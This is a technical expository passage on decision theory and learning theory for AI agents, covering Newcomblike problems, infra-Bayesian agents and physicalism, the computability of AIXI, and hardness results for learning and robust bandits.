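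*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives a more practical example. A self-driving car chooses at random each day between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers don't know which style it is using, so they treat it the same either way, and careful driving gets better results. But once many such cars are on the road and people know they are careful, drivers cut them off more often. The experiment missed this because it measured only the effect of driving carefully on a single day, and not how other drivers respond to a policy of always driving carefully. *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, 2021) studies a similar class of environments, which can simulate the agent and respond to its hypothetical behavior.

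### Newcomb's problem

The best-known example is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box contains $1. An opaque box contains $10 if a predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the agent to take both. The agent then takes either the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing").

Suppose the prediction is correct with probability $\alpha$. One-boxing earns 10 when the predictor is right and nothing otherwise, which is $10\alpha$ on average. Two-boxing earns 1 when the predictor is right and 11 when it is wrong:

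$$\alpha\cdot 1+(1-\alpha)\cdot 11=11-10\alpha.$$

One-boxing and two-boxing have the same expected value, 5.5, at $\alpha=0.55$. At $\alpha=0.9$, one-boxing earns 9 on average and two-boxing earns 2. But causal decision theory recommends two-boxing at every level of accuracy, because taking both boxes adds 1 whatever is already in the opaque box.

Aryal and colleagues ran their infra-Bayesian agent on this problem with the same payoffs. The agent could also randomize, and the predictor responded to its probability of one-boxing. The agent chose optimally, one-boxing when $\alpha$ was above 0.55 and two-boxing when it was below. But it had been given all the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. Any program that calculated each policy's expected reward from these would have made the same choices. The experiment shows that the implementation can represent a policy-dependent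 problem, but it does not test whether the agent could discover one.

### Ratifiable policies

Bell and colleagues study value-based learners, which estimate each action's reward from experience and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. Whether such a learner learns to one-box depends on what the predictor can foresee.

If the predictor predicts the action itself with accuracy $\alpha$, one-boxing yields $10\alpha$ on average and two-boxing yields $11-10\alpha$. The agent can observe these averages. Bell and colleagues point out that this version is an ordinary Markov decision process as long as the agent cannot randomize unpredictably.

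Suppose instead that the predictor knows only the agent's probability $p$ of one-boxing, and fills the opaque box with probability $p$. One-boxing then yields $10p on average and two-boxing yields $10p+1$. At $p=0.5$ the averages are 5 and 6, so the learner shifts towards two-boxing. The box is then full less often, but two-boxing still yields 1 more. If the learner settles on a policy, it two-boxes and gets 1 per round, although always one-boxing would yield 10.

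A policy is strongly ratifiable if every action it ever takes has the highest expected reward, given that the agent follows that policy. Always one-boxing is not ratifiable, because an agent known to one-box would earn 11 by unexpectedly two-boxing and only 10 by one-boxing. Always two-boxing is ratifiable, since an agent known to two-box earns 1 and would earn 0 if it one-boxed instead.

Bell and colleagues prove that a value-based learner can converge only to a strongly ratifiable policy. Their theorem assumes that the learner eventually almost always chooses an action whose estimated value is close to the highest, and that its estimates become accurate if its policy converges. Under these assumptions, a learner settling on any other policy would eventually estimate that a different action is better and switch to it. If the estimates become accurate only for actions the learner keeps trying,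 it follows only that all the actions the policy takes have equal value. Every deterministic policy meets this weaker condition, so a learner that stops exploring early might keep one-boxing by luck.

Ratifiable policies can also differ greatly in quality. Suppose an agent plays a game against an opponent who draws an action from the same policy. Each player receives 2 if both choose $a$, 1 if both choose $b$, and nothing if their choices differ. Always choosing $a$ is ratifiable, but so is always choosing $b$, which earns half as much. A third ratifiable policy chooses $a$ with probability 1/3 and earns only 2/3 on average.

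Sometimes a learner cannot converge. In the Death in Damascus problem, the agent must choose between Damascus and Aleppo, and Death predicts the agent's policy and uses the prediction to choose a city. The agent receives 10 if it avoids him. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city with probability one half, which is also optimal and earns 5 on average.

An $\varepsilon$-greedy learner takes the action with the highest estimated reward, except in a small, shrinking share of steps, when it chooses at random. It never chooses the two cities with equal probability, so it cannot converge to the ratifiable policy. If it favors Damascus, Death is nearly always there, and the estimate for Damascus falls until the learner favors Aleppo. Even if it spends half its time in each city, it gets almost no reward, because Death knows which city it currently favors.

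Softmax learners, which choose actions with probabilities that rise smoothly with the actions' estimated values, can choose every action with equal probability. But Bell and colleagues construct a problem with three actions in which the only strongly ratifiable policy is to choose each with equal probability, and learning pushes nearby policies further away from it. They prove that a broad class of learners, including softmax learners, almost surely fails to converge in this problem. A ratifiable policy always exists when rewards and transitions depend continuously on the policy, but a learner may not be able to reach it.

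### A hypothesis for each prediction

In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, an interview with Filan, Kosoy describes Newcomb-like problems as inherently non-realizable, because an agent cannot simulate a predictor that is simulating it. An infra-Bayesian agent does not need to simulate the predictor, because its credal set covers every prediction the predictor might make. For each policy the predictor might expect, the set includes an ordinary environment in which the predictor has already made that prediction. It also includes all mixtures of these environments.

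This is not enough, because the set also includes false predictions. A one-boxer might face a predictor that expected two-boxing, and would then receive nothing. The worst case for a two-boxer is 1, so a maximin agent would two-box. The original version of the theory removes false predictions with what its developers call the Nirvana trick. Any action that contradicts the prediction brings infinite reward, so the adversary, who wants the agent's reward to be low, never chooses a false prediction. For a perfect predictor, this gives:

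| Agent's choice | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing | Guaranteed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | 10 | infinite | 10 |
| Two-box | infinite | 1 | 1 |

This looks like an indirect way of excluding the cases where the predictor is wrong. A commenter on *Infra-Bayesianism distillation* suggests that an evidential decision theorist who gave those cases zero probability would act the same way. The person who replied accepts this for Newcomb's problem, but not for other scenarios.

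They differ, for example, on XOR blackmail. A house has a 1 per cent chance of a termite infestation that would cost its owner $1 million. A blackmailer knows whether there are termites and can predict whether the owner will pay. He sends a letter demanding $1,000 only if there are no termites and the owner will pay, or there are termites and the owner will not pay. An owner whose policy is to pay receives the letter 99 per cent of the time and loses $10,990 on average, compared with $10,000 for one who refuses. Evidential decision theory recommends paying, since payment is evidence that there are no termites.

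| Problem | Causal decision theory | Evidential decision theory | Infra-Bayesian agent | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | two-box | one-box | one-box | one-box |
| XOR blackmail | refuse | pay | refuse | refuse |
| Counterfactual mugging | refuse | refuse | pay | pay |

### Fuzzy infra-Bayesianism

*Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* (Gelb, 2025) replaces the infinite reward with missing probability. The probabilities in a contribution $\theta$, like those in a semimeasure, can add up to less than 1. The missing probability is the probability of a logical contradiction, which here means that the agent has acted against a perfect prediction.

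A hypothesis is now a set $\Theta$ of contributions, called a supracontribution. It is closed and convex, and it contains every contribution that lies below one of its members, including the one that is zero everywhere. The set is "fuzzy" because a distribution can belong to it to a degree. If the set contains 0.7 times a distribution but no larger multiple, the degree of membership is 0.7. The agent measures outcomes by a loss $L$ between 0 and 1, and it evaluates a policy by the highest expected loss in the set:

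$$\mathbb{E}_\Theta[L]=\max_{\theta\in\Theta}\sum_x\theta(x)L(x).$$

Missing probability adds nothing to this sum, so a contradiction counts as the best possible outcome for the agent. In universal artificial intelligence, Wyeth and Hutter instead assign missing probability to the worst continuation.

In counterfactual mugging, let the loss be 0 for receiving $10,000, 0.99 for receiving nothing and 1 for losing $100. If the agent would pay and the predictor expects this, the expected loss is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. If the predictor expects a refusal, the agent contradicts the prediction after heads, so only the tails case counts and the loss is 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495. The worst case for paying is therefore 0.5. An agent that would refuse has a loss of 0.99 if the predictor expects the refusal, so paying is the better policy.

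In Gelb's general construction, the state of the environment consists of the predicted policy and the observations so far. At the start of each episode, the adversary may choose any prediction. While the agent acts as predicted, the rules of the problem determine the next observation. If the agent deviates, the remaining probability drops to zero. An agent with this hypothesis in its class can have low regret over many episodes only if it learns to act optimally in Newcomb's problem. This guarantee holds only if the designer included the hypothesis, and it does not provide an efficient learning algorithm.

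### Transparent boxes and pseudocausality

The construction can fail if the agent sees what is in both boxes before choosing. Suppose the predictor puts $10 in the second box only if it predicts that the agent would take that box alone on seeing it full. An agent that would do so always finds the box full and earns $10, while an agent that would take both always finds it empty and earns $1.

The infra-Bayesian agent cannot tell these policies apart:

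| Agent's plan | Predictor expects it to leave the $1 if the box is full | Predictor expects it to take both if the box is full | Guaranteed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take both if empty, one if full | box full, earns 10 | box empty, earns 1 | 1 |
| Always take both | box full, contradiction | box empty, earns 1 | 1 |

In the first row, the second prediction is false, but the box is empty, so the agent's behavior with a full box is never tested. The adversary can make this prediction in every episode without losing any probability. Both plans therefore guarantee 1, and the agent has no reason to prefer the one that would actually earn 10.

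Gelb's pseudocausality condition excludes such cases. A policy $\pi$ is indistinguishable from $\pi^*$ if $\pi^*$ would have taken the same actions in every history that $\pi$ can produce in the real problem. A problem is pseudocausal if it has an optimal policy $\pi^*$ such that every policy indistinguishable from $\pi^*$ is also optimal. The transparent-box problem is not pseudocausal. An agent that always takes both boxes only ever sees an empty second box. The optimal policy in the table would also take both boxes in that case, so the agent's policy is indistinguishable from it, but the agent earns 1 instead of 10.

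For pseudocausal problems, Gelb proves that the lowest loss the agent can guarantee over repeated episodes approaches the true optimum as the discount factor $\gamma$ approaches 1. Policies that are optimal for the hypothesis in this limit are also optimal for the real problem. The proof considers an agent that follows $\pi^*$ in every episode. Each false prediction that would make the agent do worse than the optimum has at least some fixed probability of leading to a contradiction. If that probability is 0.1, then after 50 such predictions the probability that no contradiction has occurred is at most about 0.5 per cent. The adversary can therefore harm the agent in only a few episodes before its choices stop mattering.

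Slight noise fixes the transparent-box problem. Suppose the predictor fills the box 1 per cent of the time even when it expects the agent to take both. An agent that leaves the $1 when the box is full then has a 1 per cent chance per episode of exposing a false prediction. If the adversary makes that prediction 500 times in a row, the chance that it is never exposed is only 0.7 per cent. Over enough episodes, leaving the $1 becomes the optimal policy. If contradictions earned infinite reward, a single episode would be enough, because a 1 per cent chance of infinite reward has infinite expected value.

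How serious the noiseless failure is depends on what one expects of a learning agent. An agent normally learns by discarding hypotheses that its observations rule out. To succeed here, an agent whose hypothesis gives a full box probability zero would have to keep following a plan for a full box. It may be unreasonable to ask this of a learner. But the agent loses 9 per episode, and functional decision theory recommends the optimal policy in all of Gelb's examples. That theory chooses as if setting the output of the agent's decision procedure wherever it occurs. Gelb answers that infra-Bayesian decision theory is defined precisely enough to run as code in an agent that learns from its environment.

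### How an agent can find itself in the physical world

In all these examples, the designer decides where the agent ends and the environment begins. Embedded versions of AIXI are attempts to remove this boundary, as is infra-Bayesian physicalism, a later extension of infra-Bayesianism (Kosoy and Appel, 2021).

An agent with a fixed boundary needs hypotheses about its own observations. The laws of physics become such a hypothesis only when combined with an output rule, as with the simulated universes in Solomonoff induction. Kosoy calls these output rules bridge rules, and they can be far more complex than the laws themselves. Kosoy told Filan that this distorts the agent's judgment of what is simple. For example, if someone throws a towel over the agent's camera and every pixel goes black, the agent might consider the hypothesis that a constant of physics changes whenever all its pixels are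 black. This adds very little complexity to a description in terms of pixels, but it is absurd as physics because the laws of nature would have to depend on one particular camera.

A physicalist agent's hypotheses describe the universe from outside. Each is a joint hypothesis about physical states and the outputs of computations, and it can leave both partly unspecified. The agent knows its own program and searches the hypothesized universe for places where that program runs. The agent can expect to observe the inputs the program receives there. If the program doesn't run in that universe, the agent doesn't exist there and can more or less ignore the hypothesis.

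To carry out this search, the agent must determine which programs a universe runs. Kosoy and Appel do this with the bridge transform, whose central idea is that a universe runs a program if the universe's physical state depends on the program's output. Suppose the agent doesn't know whether a program $P$ outputs 0 or 1. In one universe a lamp is on exactly when $P$ outputs 1, and in another the lamp is always on.

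We test the claim that $P$ outputs 1 but the universe does not run it by changing the output to 0 and leaving the lamp as it is. This combination is impossible in the first universe, so the claim fails and $P$ must be running. The second universe allows it, so the test does not refute the claim there.

This test needs Knightian uncertainty about $P$. If the hypothesis fixed $P$'s output at 1, changing it to 0 would contradict the hypothesis in both universes, and the agent would conclude that both run $P$. Assigning each output a probability of one half would not help, because changing every 1 to a 0 would raise the probability of 0 from one half to 1. With ordinary probability distributions, nearly every program would appear to be running everywhere.

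Infra-Bayesian physicalism may also help with the transparent-box version of Newcomb's problem. When the predictor runs the agent's program on the input "full box", the program's output becomes part of the physical world, even if the real box is empty. The agent can then treat the predictor's run as an instance of itself, which gives it a reason to leave the $1.

### The monotonicity principle

The bridge transform treats the claims "$P$ runs" and "$P$ does not run" differently. The second must survive a change in $P$'s output. The first faces no such test, because once the universe runs $P$, its output is a physical fact and no alternative remains to be checked. A hypothesis can therefore force the conclusion that a program runs, but never that it does not:

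| Claim | Lamp depends on $P$ | Lamp is always on |
|---|---|---|
| $P$ outputs 1 and runs | permitted | permitted |
| $P$ outputs 1 and does not run | excluded | permitted |

The agent evaluates each universe by the worst case it permits. If its loss is 0 when $P$ runs and 1 when it doesn't, the worst-case loss is 0 in the first universe and 1 in the second, so the agent prefers the first. If the losses are reversed, so that running $P$ is bad, the worst-case loss is 1 in both universes, because both permit $P$ to run. The agent then has no reason to prefer the second universe, where $P$ has no effect.

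The general argument has the same form. Let $y$ be the true outputs of all programs, and let $C$ be the set of possible outputs that are compatible with what the universe has computed. Running more programs makes $C$ smaller, because it rules out more alternatives. If a hypothesis permits $C$, it also permits every smaller set that still contains $y$. An agent with loss $L(y,C)$ therefore acts as if its loss were

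$$\bar L(y,C)=\max_{C'\subseteq C,\; y\in C'}L(y,C').$$

When $C$ shrinks, the maximum is taken over fewer sets, so it can't increase. Running an extra program thus never makes things worse by the agent's standards. The agent therefore can't prefer that fewer computations run, which is called the monotonicity principle.

A physicalist agent can want a program to run or be indifferent to whether it runs, but it cannot want the program not to run as an end in itself. Matolcsi objects that this conflicts with human values, because most people would prefer that a program simulating a mind in torment not run.

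The principle allows some preferences about suffering. If a computer can run only one program, the agent may choose a happy mind over a tormented one, because it can value the happy one more. But it never prefers an idle computer to one running the tormented mind. Anyone who accepts the principle as an account of human values must hold that no experience is worse than having none, or find another explanation for the wish to prevent suffering.

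In a comment a year after *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy called the apparent conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory, and wrote that every solution she knew required "biting a strange philosophical bullet". She still considered the theory her best guess about how an agent without a fixed boundary should reason.

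## Limits set by computation

Infra-Bayesian physicalism, like most of the theory discussed so far, places no limit on the agent's computing power. But learning requires both enough data and an algorithm that can turn the data into good predictions or decisions in a reasonable time. A finite VC dimension guarantees that a finite number of examples is enough for yes-no prediction, but not that a fast algorithm exists.

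### Parity functions with and without noise

A hidden subset of the positions in a string of bits defines a parity function. The label is 1 if the bits in those positions contain an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. Let $s_i$ be 1 if position $i$ belongs to the subset. Each example is then a linear equation, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. If 110 has label 1, 011 has label 1 and 111 has label 0, the equations are

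$$s_1+s_2=1,\qquad s_2+s_3=1,\qquad s_1+s_2+s_3=0.$$

The first and third give $s_3=1$, so $s_2=0$ and $s_1=1$. The subset consists of the first and third positions.

For strings of 1,000 bits, 1,010 random examples determine the subset with probability above 0.999. Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving linear equations, finds it in about a billion steps, which a computer can do in seconds.

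Now suppose each label is wrong with probability 0.1. With 4,000 examples, the data still contain enough information to identify the true subset. It disagrees with about 10 per cent of the labels, while a typical wrong subset disagrees with about 50 per cent, and even the closest wrong subset almost certainly disagrees with more than 20 per cent. But elimination adds equations together, and their errors add up too. A sum of ten equations is correct with probability 0.55, and a sum of 100 is almost useless. Checking every subset would take $2^{1000}$ checks. The learner could instead run elimination on 1,000 examples picked at random, but the chance that all their labels are correct is about $2\times10^{-46}$.

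Nobody has proved that noisy parities are hard to learn. Researchers often assume they are in order to derive other hardness results, as Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz note in *Complexity theoretic limitations on learning DNF's* (2014).

### Halfspaces that almost fit

Halfspace classifiers, one of the oldest hypothesis classes in machine learning, multiply each of $n$ input coordinates by a weight, add the results and output the sign of the total. The class has VC dimension $n$, so the number of examples needed for agnostic learning grows only in proportion to $n$. Each example gives a linear inequality that the weights must satisfy to classify it correctly, so if some halfspace fits all the examples, linear programming can find one in polynomial time.

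The problem seems to become much harder if even the best halfspace makes a few mistakes. Daniely (2015), in *Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces*, proves conditionally that, for any constants $\eta>0$ and $c>0$, no polynomial-time learner can guarantee an error of at most $\tfrac12-n^{-c}$, even if some halfspace has an error of at most $\eta$. So when the best halfspace misclassifies 1 per cent of inputs, a polynomial-time learner cannot guarantee even a 49 per cent error for large $n$. This holds even if the learner may output a predictor that isn't a halfspace.

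The result rests on an assumption about $K$-XOR formulas, which are lists of constraints that each fix the parity of $K$ out of $n$ variables. In a long random formula, every assignment satisfies only about half the constraints. Daniely assumes that, for some constants $c>0$ and $\eta<\tfrac12$ and every $K$, no efficient algorithm can distinguish random formulas with $n^{c\sqrt K\log K}$ constraints from formulas of the same length in which some assignment satisfies a fraction $1-\eta$. With $\eta=0$, Gaussian elimination would distinguish the two. For constant $\eta>0$, the best algorithms he cites need about $n^{K/2}$ constraints, which is far more than $n^{c\sqrt K\log K}$ when $K$ is large.

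One could use a fast learner to distinguish structured data from noise by training it on part of a sample and testing it on the rest. Its error would be close to one half if the labels were coin tosses, and noticeably lower if some halfspace fitted nearly all of them. The proof turns formulas into samples of these two kinds.

Assuming only that P ≠ NP would be better, but nobody knows how to derive such a result from that, mainly because the learner may output any kind of predictor. There is also some reason for caution about the assumption used instead, since other researchers refuted an earlier, more speculative assumption about a year after Daniely and his colleagues proposed it. Daniely proves a similar result without any unproven assumption for algorithms that use the data only to estimate averages, which include versions of most known learning algorithms. Both results concern the worst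 distribution of inputs. If the inputs are uniformly distributed, efficient algorithms can come close to the best halfspace.

### A learning problem that set theory leaves open

For one learning problem, the standard axioms of mathematics do not settle whether any learner exists. *Learnability can be undecidable* (Ben-David, Hrubeš, Moran and colleagues, 2019) introduces the problem with the example of a website whose owner wants to show the advertisement whose target group visits most often. The owner has a sample of visitors but does not know how often each kind of visitor comes.

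In the version they analyze, an unknown distribution gives all its probability to finitely many points between 0 and 1. The learner sees $m$ independent draws and must output a finite set of points. With probability at least 2/3, that set must contain at least 2/3 of the distribution's probability. The same $m$ must work for every such distribution.

If the points were natural numbers, three draws would be enough. The learner would output every number up to the largest one it has seen. This set contains less than 2/3 of the probability only if all three draws fall in a region with less than 2/3, which happens with probability below 8/27.

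The usual order of the real numbers between 0 and 1 lacks this property, since infinitely many of them lie below any positive number. The continuum hypothesis is the claim that no set is larger than the set of natural numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. If it is true, one can reorder the real numbers so that each has only countably many predecessors, which can be listed as first, second, third and so on.

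This makes it possible to compress three points into two. One keeps the point that comes last in the new order. The other two appear in its list of predecessors, and one also keeps whichever appears later there. From these two points, one can reconstruct a finite set that contains all three. It consists of the last point and its listed predecessors up to and including the other point kept. Ben-David and colleagues prove that a learner exists exactly when, for some $m$, $m+1$ points can always be compressed to $m$ in this way.

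Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that the standard axioms neither prove nor refute the continuum hypothesis. The axioms are also consistent with the set of real numbers being so large that no such compression exists, so they cannot settle whether the problem is learnable.

The result does not affect ordinary finite problems. A computer that stores numbers in 64 bits can represent at most $2^{64}$ of them, so the learner can output the whole set without seeing any data. Even if all fractions are allowed, the method for natural numbers still works, because fractions can be listed. The theorem also allows a learner to be any function from samples to sets, even one that no program can compute. The theorem rules out a general counterpart of the VC dimension, that is, a quantity that is defined by questions about finitely many points and sets and determines learnability in every such model.

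Ordinary yes-no prediction has a different kind of undecidability, in that no algorithm can always tell whether a class of functions is PAC learnable. Any program $P$ defines a class containing every function from the natural numbers to {0, 1} that equals 0 on all inputs from the step at which $P$ halts. If $P$ halts, the class is finite and therefore PAC learnable. If $P$ never halts, the class contains every function and is not learnable. An algorithm that could always tell whether such a class is learnable would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

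### How incomputable AIXI is

No program can compute AIXI's policy exactly. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves this by contradiction. If such a program existed, a computable environment could run it and give reward 0 as long as the agent did what the program predicted, and reward 1 forever after any deviation. As AIXI followed its policy and earned nothing, its estimate of that policy's value would approach zero. But, as in Orseau's proof that AIXI is not asymptotically optimal, the weight AIXI gives the true environment would never fall below its prior weight, so AIXI would always expect at least that much from a deviation. It would therefore eventually deviate, which contradicts the assumption that the program computes its policy.

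Some incomputable functions are limit-computable, which means that a program can make a series of guesses that converges to the right value. For example, a program can guess that another program $P$ never halts, run $P$, and change its answer if $P$ halts. The final guess is always right, but while $P$ is still running, there is in general no way to tell whether the current guess is final. The reflective oracle that Leike and colleagues construct is also limit-computable.

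The arithmetical hierarchy classifies problems by the number of alternating "there is" and "for all" statements they require. "Program $P$ halts" is in the class $\Sigma_1$ because it means that there is a step at which $P$ stops. "$P$ halts on every input" is in $\Pi_2$ because it means that for every input there is such a step. The class $\Delta_1$ contains the computable problems and $\Delta_2$ the limit-computable ones. Problems in $\Delta_3$ are limit-computable for a machine with an oracle for the halting problem, and $\Delta_4$ requires a stronger oracle.

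Leike and Hutter place Solomonoff induction and AIXI as follows. The levels for policies are upper bounds.

| What is to be computed | Level |
|---|---|
| Solomonoff's $M(x)$ | $\Sigma_1$, approachable from below |
| Probability of the next bit under $M$ | $\Delta_2$ |
| AIXI, original infinite-horizon definition | $\Delta_4$ |
| The same, $\varepsilon$-optimal | $\Delta_3$ |
| AIXI, revised infinite-horizon definition | $\Delta_3$ |
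| The same, $\varepsilon$-optimal | $\Delta_2$ |

A policy is $\varepsilon$-optimal if, after every history, its value is within $\varepsilon$ of the best attainable. Requiring only $\varepsilon$-optimality avoids the problem of ties between actions, which a program can never confirm by making its estimates more precise. If the program switches only when another action has an estimated value higher by a suitable fixed margin, it eventually stops switching and loses little value.

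The other difficulty comes from Hutter's original definition of value for an infinite horizon, which counts only rewards in futures that never end. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1, after which the environment stops responding. Another gives 0.01, followed by zero reward forever. Under this definition, the first action has value 0, so AIXI takes the second. To apply the definition, a program has to determine whether the environment will respond at every future step, which is a $\Pi_2$ question. For some universal computers, this makes even $\varepsilon$-optimal AIXI impossible to approximate by finite computation.

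Leike and Hutter's revised definition counts every reward the agent receives, whether or not the environment later stops. Further computation can then only raise a program's estimate of the total reward, so the program can approach the total from below. With this definition, for every universal computer, some $\varepsilon$-optimal version of AIXI is limit-computable. The same holds for an agent with a finite lifetime.

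Limit-computability gives no bound on how long an approximation takes to settle, whereas Hutter's AIXI$tl$ has a definite running time. It considers all programs of at most $l$ bits that take at most $t$ steps per action. Each program must output an action and an estimate of its own future reward. AIXI$tl$ first searches all proofs up to a chosen length and keeps only the programs that provably never overestimate their reward. At each step, it runs all of these and takes the action with the highest estimate.

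This takes about $t\cdot2^l$ steps per action. The initial search takes additional time, exponential in the length of the proofs. If each program runs for a microsecond, a limit of 50 bits means about 36 years per action, and each further bit doubles the time. The guarantee covers only programs with a short enough proof, so AIXI$tl$ may exclude a program that works well.

### A fast learner for robust bandits

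In infra-Bayesianism, the first polynomial-time learner with a regret bound of order $\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors, is for a linear version of the robust bandit. Kosoy and Pathak take the arms $x$ and the outcomes $y$ from two Euclidean balls, which can have any number of dimensions. The reward is a linear function of both, and a hypothesis consists of linear equations,

$$Cy+Bx+d=0,$$

that the expected outcome of each arm must satisfy. As in Kosoy's earlier work, the solutions of these equations must not merely graze the ball of outcomes.

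A definition of "fast" must require more than that each decision take time polynomial in the size of the problem and the number of rounds $T$, and that average regret go to zero, because a learner could meet both conditions by waiting. Suppose an exhaustive search takes $2^{50}$ steps. The learner can play any arm for the first $2^{50}$ rounds while carrying out one step of the search per round, and then play the best arm forever. Its average regret goes to zero, although it learns nothing useful for about $10^{15}$ rounds.

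Kosoy and Pathak therefore require regret to be at most $T^{1-\alpha}$ times a polynomial in the problem's size, for some fixed $\alpha>0$. For a problem of size 50, a bound of $50^3\sqrt T$ is about $4\times10^{12}$ after $2^{50}$ rounds. The waiting learner's regret can be hundreds of times larger.

Their learner combines the arm and outcome into one vector $w=(1,x,y)$. The true equations say that the vector with the expected outcome lies in some unknown linear subspace. The learner summarizes what it has seen in a matrix $V$, which starts as the identity matrix. The quantity

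$$p_V(x,y)=w^{\mathsf T}V^{-1}w$$

is small when $w$ resembles earlier observations and large when it does not. The vectors $w$ with $w^{\mathsf T}V^{-1}w\le1$ form an ellipsoid, which grows in the directions the learner observes. With the balls rescaled to radius 1, the algorithm repeats four steps:

1. For every arm, find the lowest value of $r(x,y)+\lambda\,p_V(x,y)$ over all outcomes $y$, where $\lambda$ is about $\sqrt T$. Choose the arm for which this value is highest.
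2. Play that arm repeatedly and keep the average outcome $\bar y$ up to date.
3. Stop after $n$ rounds if $n\,p_V(x,\bar y)\ge1$.
4. Add $n\,\bar w\bar w^{\mathsf T}$ to $V$, where $\bar w=(1,x,\bar y)$, and return to the first step.

The term with $\lambda$ makes the choice optimistic, because a bad outcome lowers an arm's score only if it resembles what the learner has already seen. Suppose $x$ and $y$ have length 1, and the learner keeps choosing the same arm and seeing the same outcome. Its blocks then last 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 rounds. If the next block starts with the opposite outcome, $-y$, then $p_V$ is at least 8/3, and the block ends after one round.

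Every completed block at least doubles the determinant of $V$. The determinant grows at most polynomially with $T$, so the number of blocks grows at most logarithmically. Each block adds at most $4\lambda$ to the regret, plus an amount of order $1/\lambda$ for each round. With $\lambda\approx\sqrt T$, the total regret is of order $\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors. An earlier version with blocks of fixed length had regret of order $T^{2/3}$, because it continued each block to the end even when the first few outcomes were surprising. Kosoy and Pathak credit the improvement to GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model that worked from their notes.

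The first step is the hardest to compute because it requires finding a maximum over arms of a minimum over outcomes. Kosoy and Pathak use duality to turn the minimum into a maximum. This leaves one quadratic optimization problem with six constraints, however many dimensions the balls have. An algorithm by Daniel Bienstock solves such problems to any desired accuracy in polynomial time. An error of $1/T$ in each choice adds at most 1 to the total regret.

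The learner runs in polynomial time, but its guarantee takes many rounds to become useful. With five-dimensional arms and outcomes, a reward that ranges from −1 to 1 and the most favorable angle, the explicit bound on average regret falls below 1 only after about 60 trillion rounds. The learner may do much better than this bound in practice, but Kosoy and Pathak report no experiments.

### Small changes that make the problem NP-hard

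The shape of the two balls matters. Kosoy and Pathak prove that any of three changes makes the problem NP-hard:

- replacing the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the higher-dimensional counterpart of a triangle;
- replacing the ball of arms with a polytope, a shape with flat faces such as a cube;
- letting the coefficients of the outcome depend on the arm, which makes the constraints trilinear (linear in the arm, the hypothesis and the outcome separately).

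A cube of arms shows where the difficulty comes from. Take a network of points joined by $m$ lines, and let an arm assign each point $i$ a number $x_i$ between −1 and 1. The hypothesis fixes one expected outcome coordinate for each line, equal to $(x_i-x_j)/4m$. One further coordinate, $s$, is free and is also the reward. Since the outcome must stay inside a ball of radius 1, the lowest reward the adversary can cause is

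$$-\sqrt{1-\frac{1}{16m^2}\sum_{\text{lines}}(x_i-x_j)^2}.$$

The best arm makes the sum as large as possible, and a corner of the cube, where every $x_i$ is 1 or −1, attains this maximum. The signs of the $x_i$ at that corner divide the points into two groups with as many lines as possible between them. Finding such a division is the maximum-cut problem, which is NP-hard. For a square, grouping opposite corners together cuts all four sides and guarantees −0.968, while grouping neighboring corners together cuts only two and guarantees −0.984.

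In this example, planning is hard even though the agent already knows the true hypothesis. Learning is also hard, because a fast learner could be turned into a fast planner by running it against a simulated adversary that always picks nearly the worst permitted outcome. If the learner's regret is low, most of the arms it plays must be nearly optimal, so an arm from a random round probably is too. A fast randomized learner would therefore give fast randomized algorithms for every problem in NP, and a fast deterministic one would imply P = NP.

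A learner can handle some shapes with corners efficiently. If the arms form a simplex and the outcomes a ball, the learner needs to consider only the simplex's corners, which number one more than its dimension. It can treat each corner as a separate arm and use Exp3. This method would be far too slow for a cube in 50 dimensions, which has $2^{50}$ corners.

Planning can also be easy when learning is hard. In Kosoy and Pathak's example, each arm is a group of $k$ out of $n$ people, and each hypothesis corresponds to one such group. The outcome assigns every pair of people a number between 0 and 1, and the reward is the average over the pairs in the chosen group. The hypothesis says that each pair in its group has an expected value of 1, and it doesn't constrain the other pairs. An agent that knows the hypothesis only has to choose that group.

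Now suppose the adversary picks a network of friendships that contains a group of $k$ mutual friends. In every round it shows the same outcome, with 1 for each pair of friends and 0 for every other pair. This outcome is consistent with any hypothesis that names a group of $k$ mutual friends. Any other choice loses at least $1/q$ per round, where $q=k(k-1)/2$ is the number of pairs in a group, so a learner with low regret must find such a group. This is the clique problem, which is NP-hard. The learner gets all its information in the first round, so further data cannot help it.
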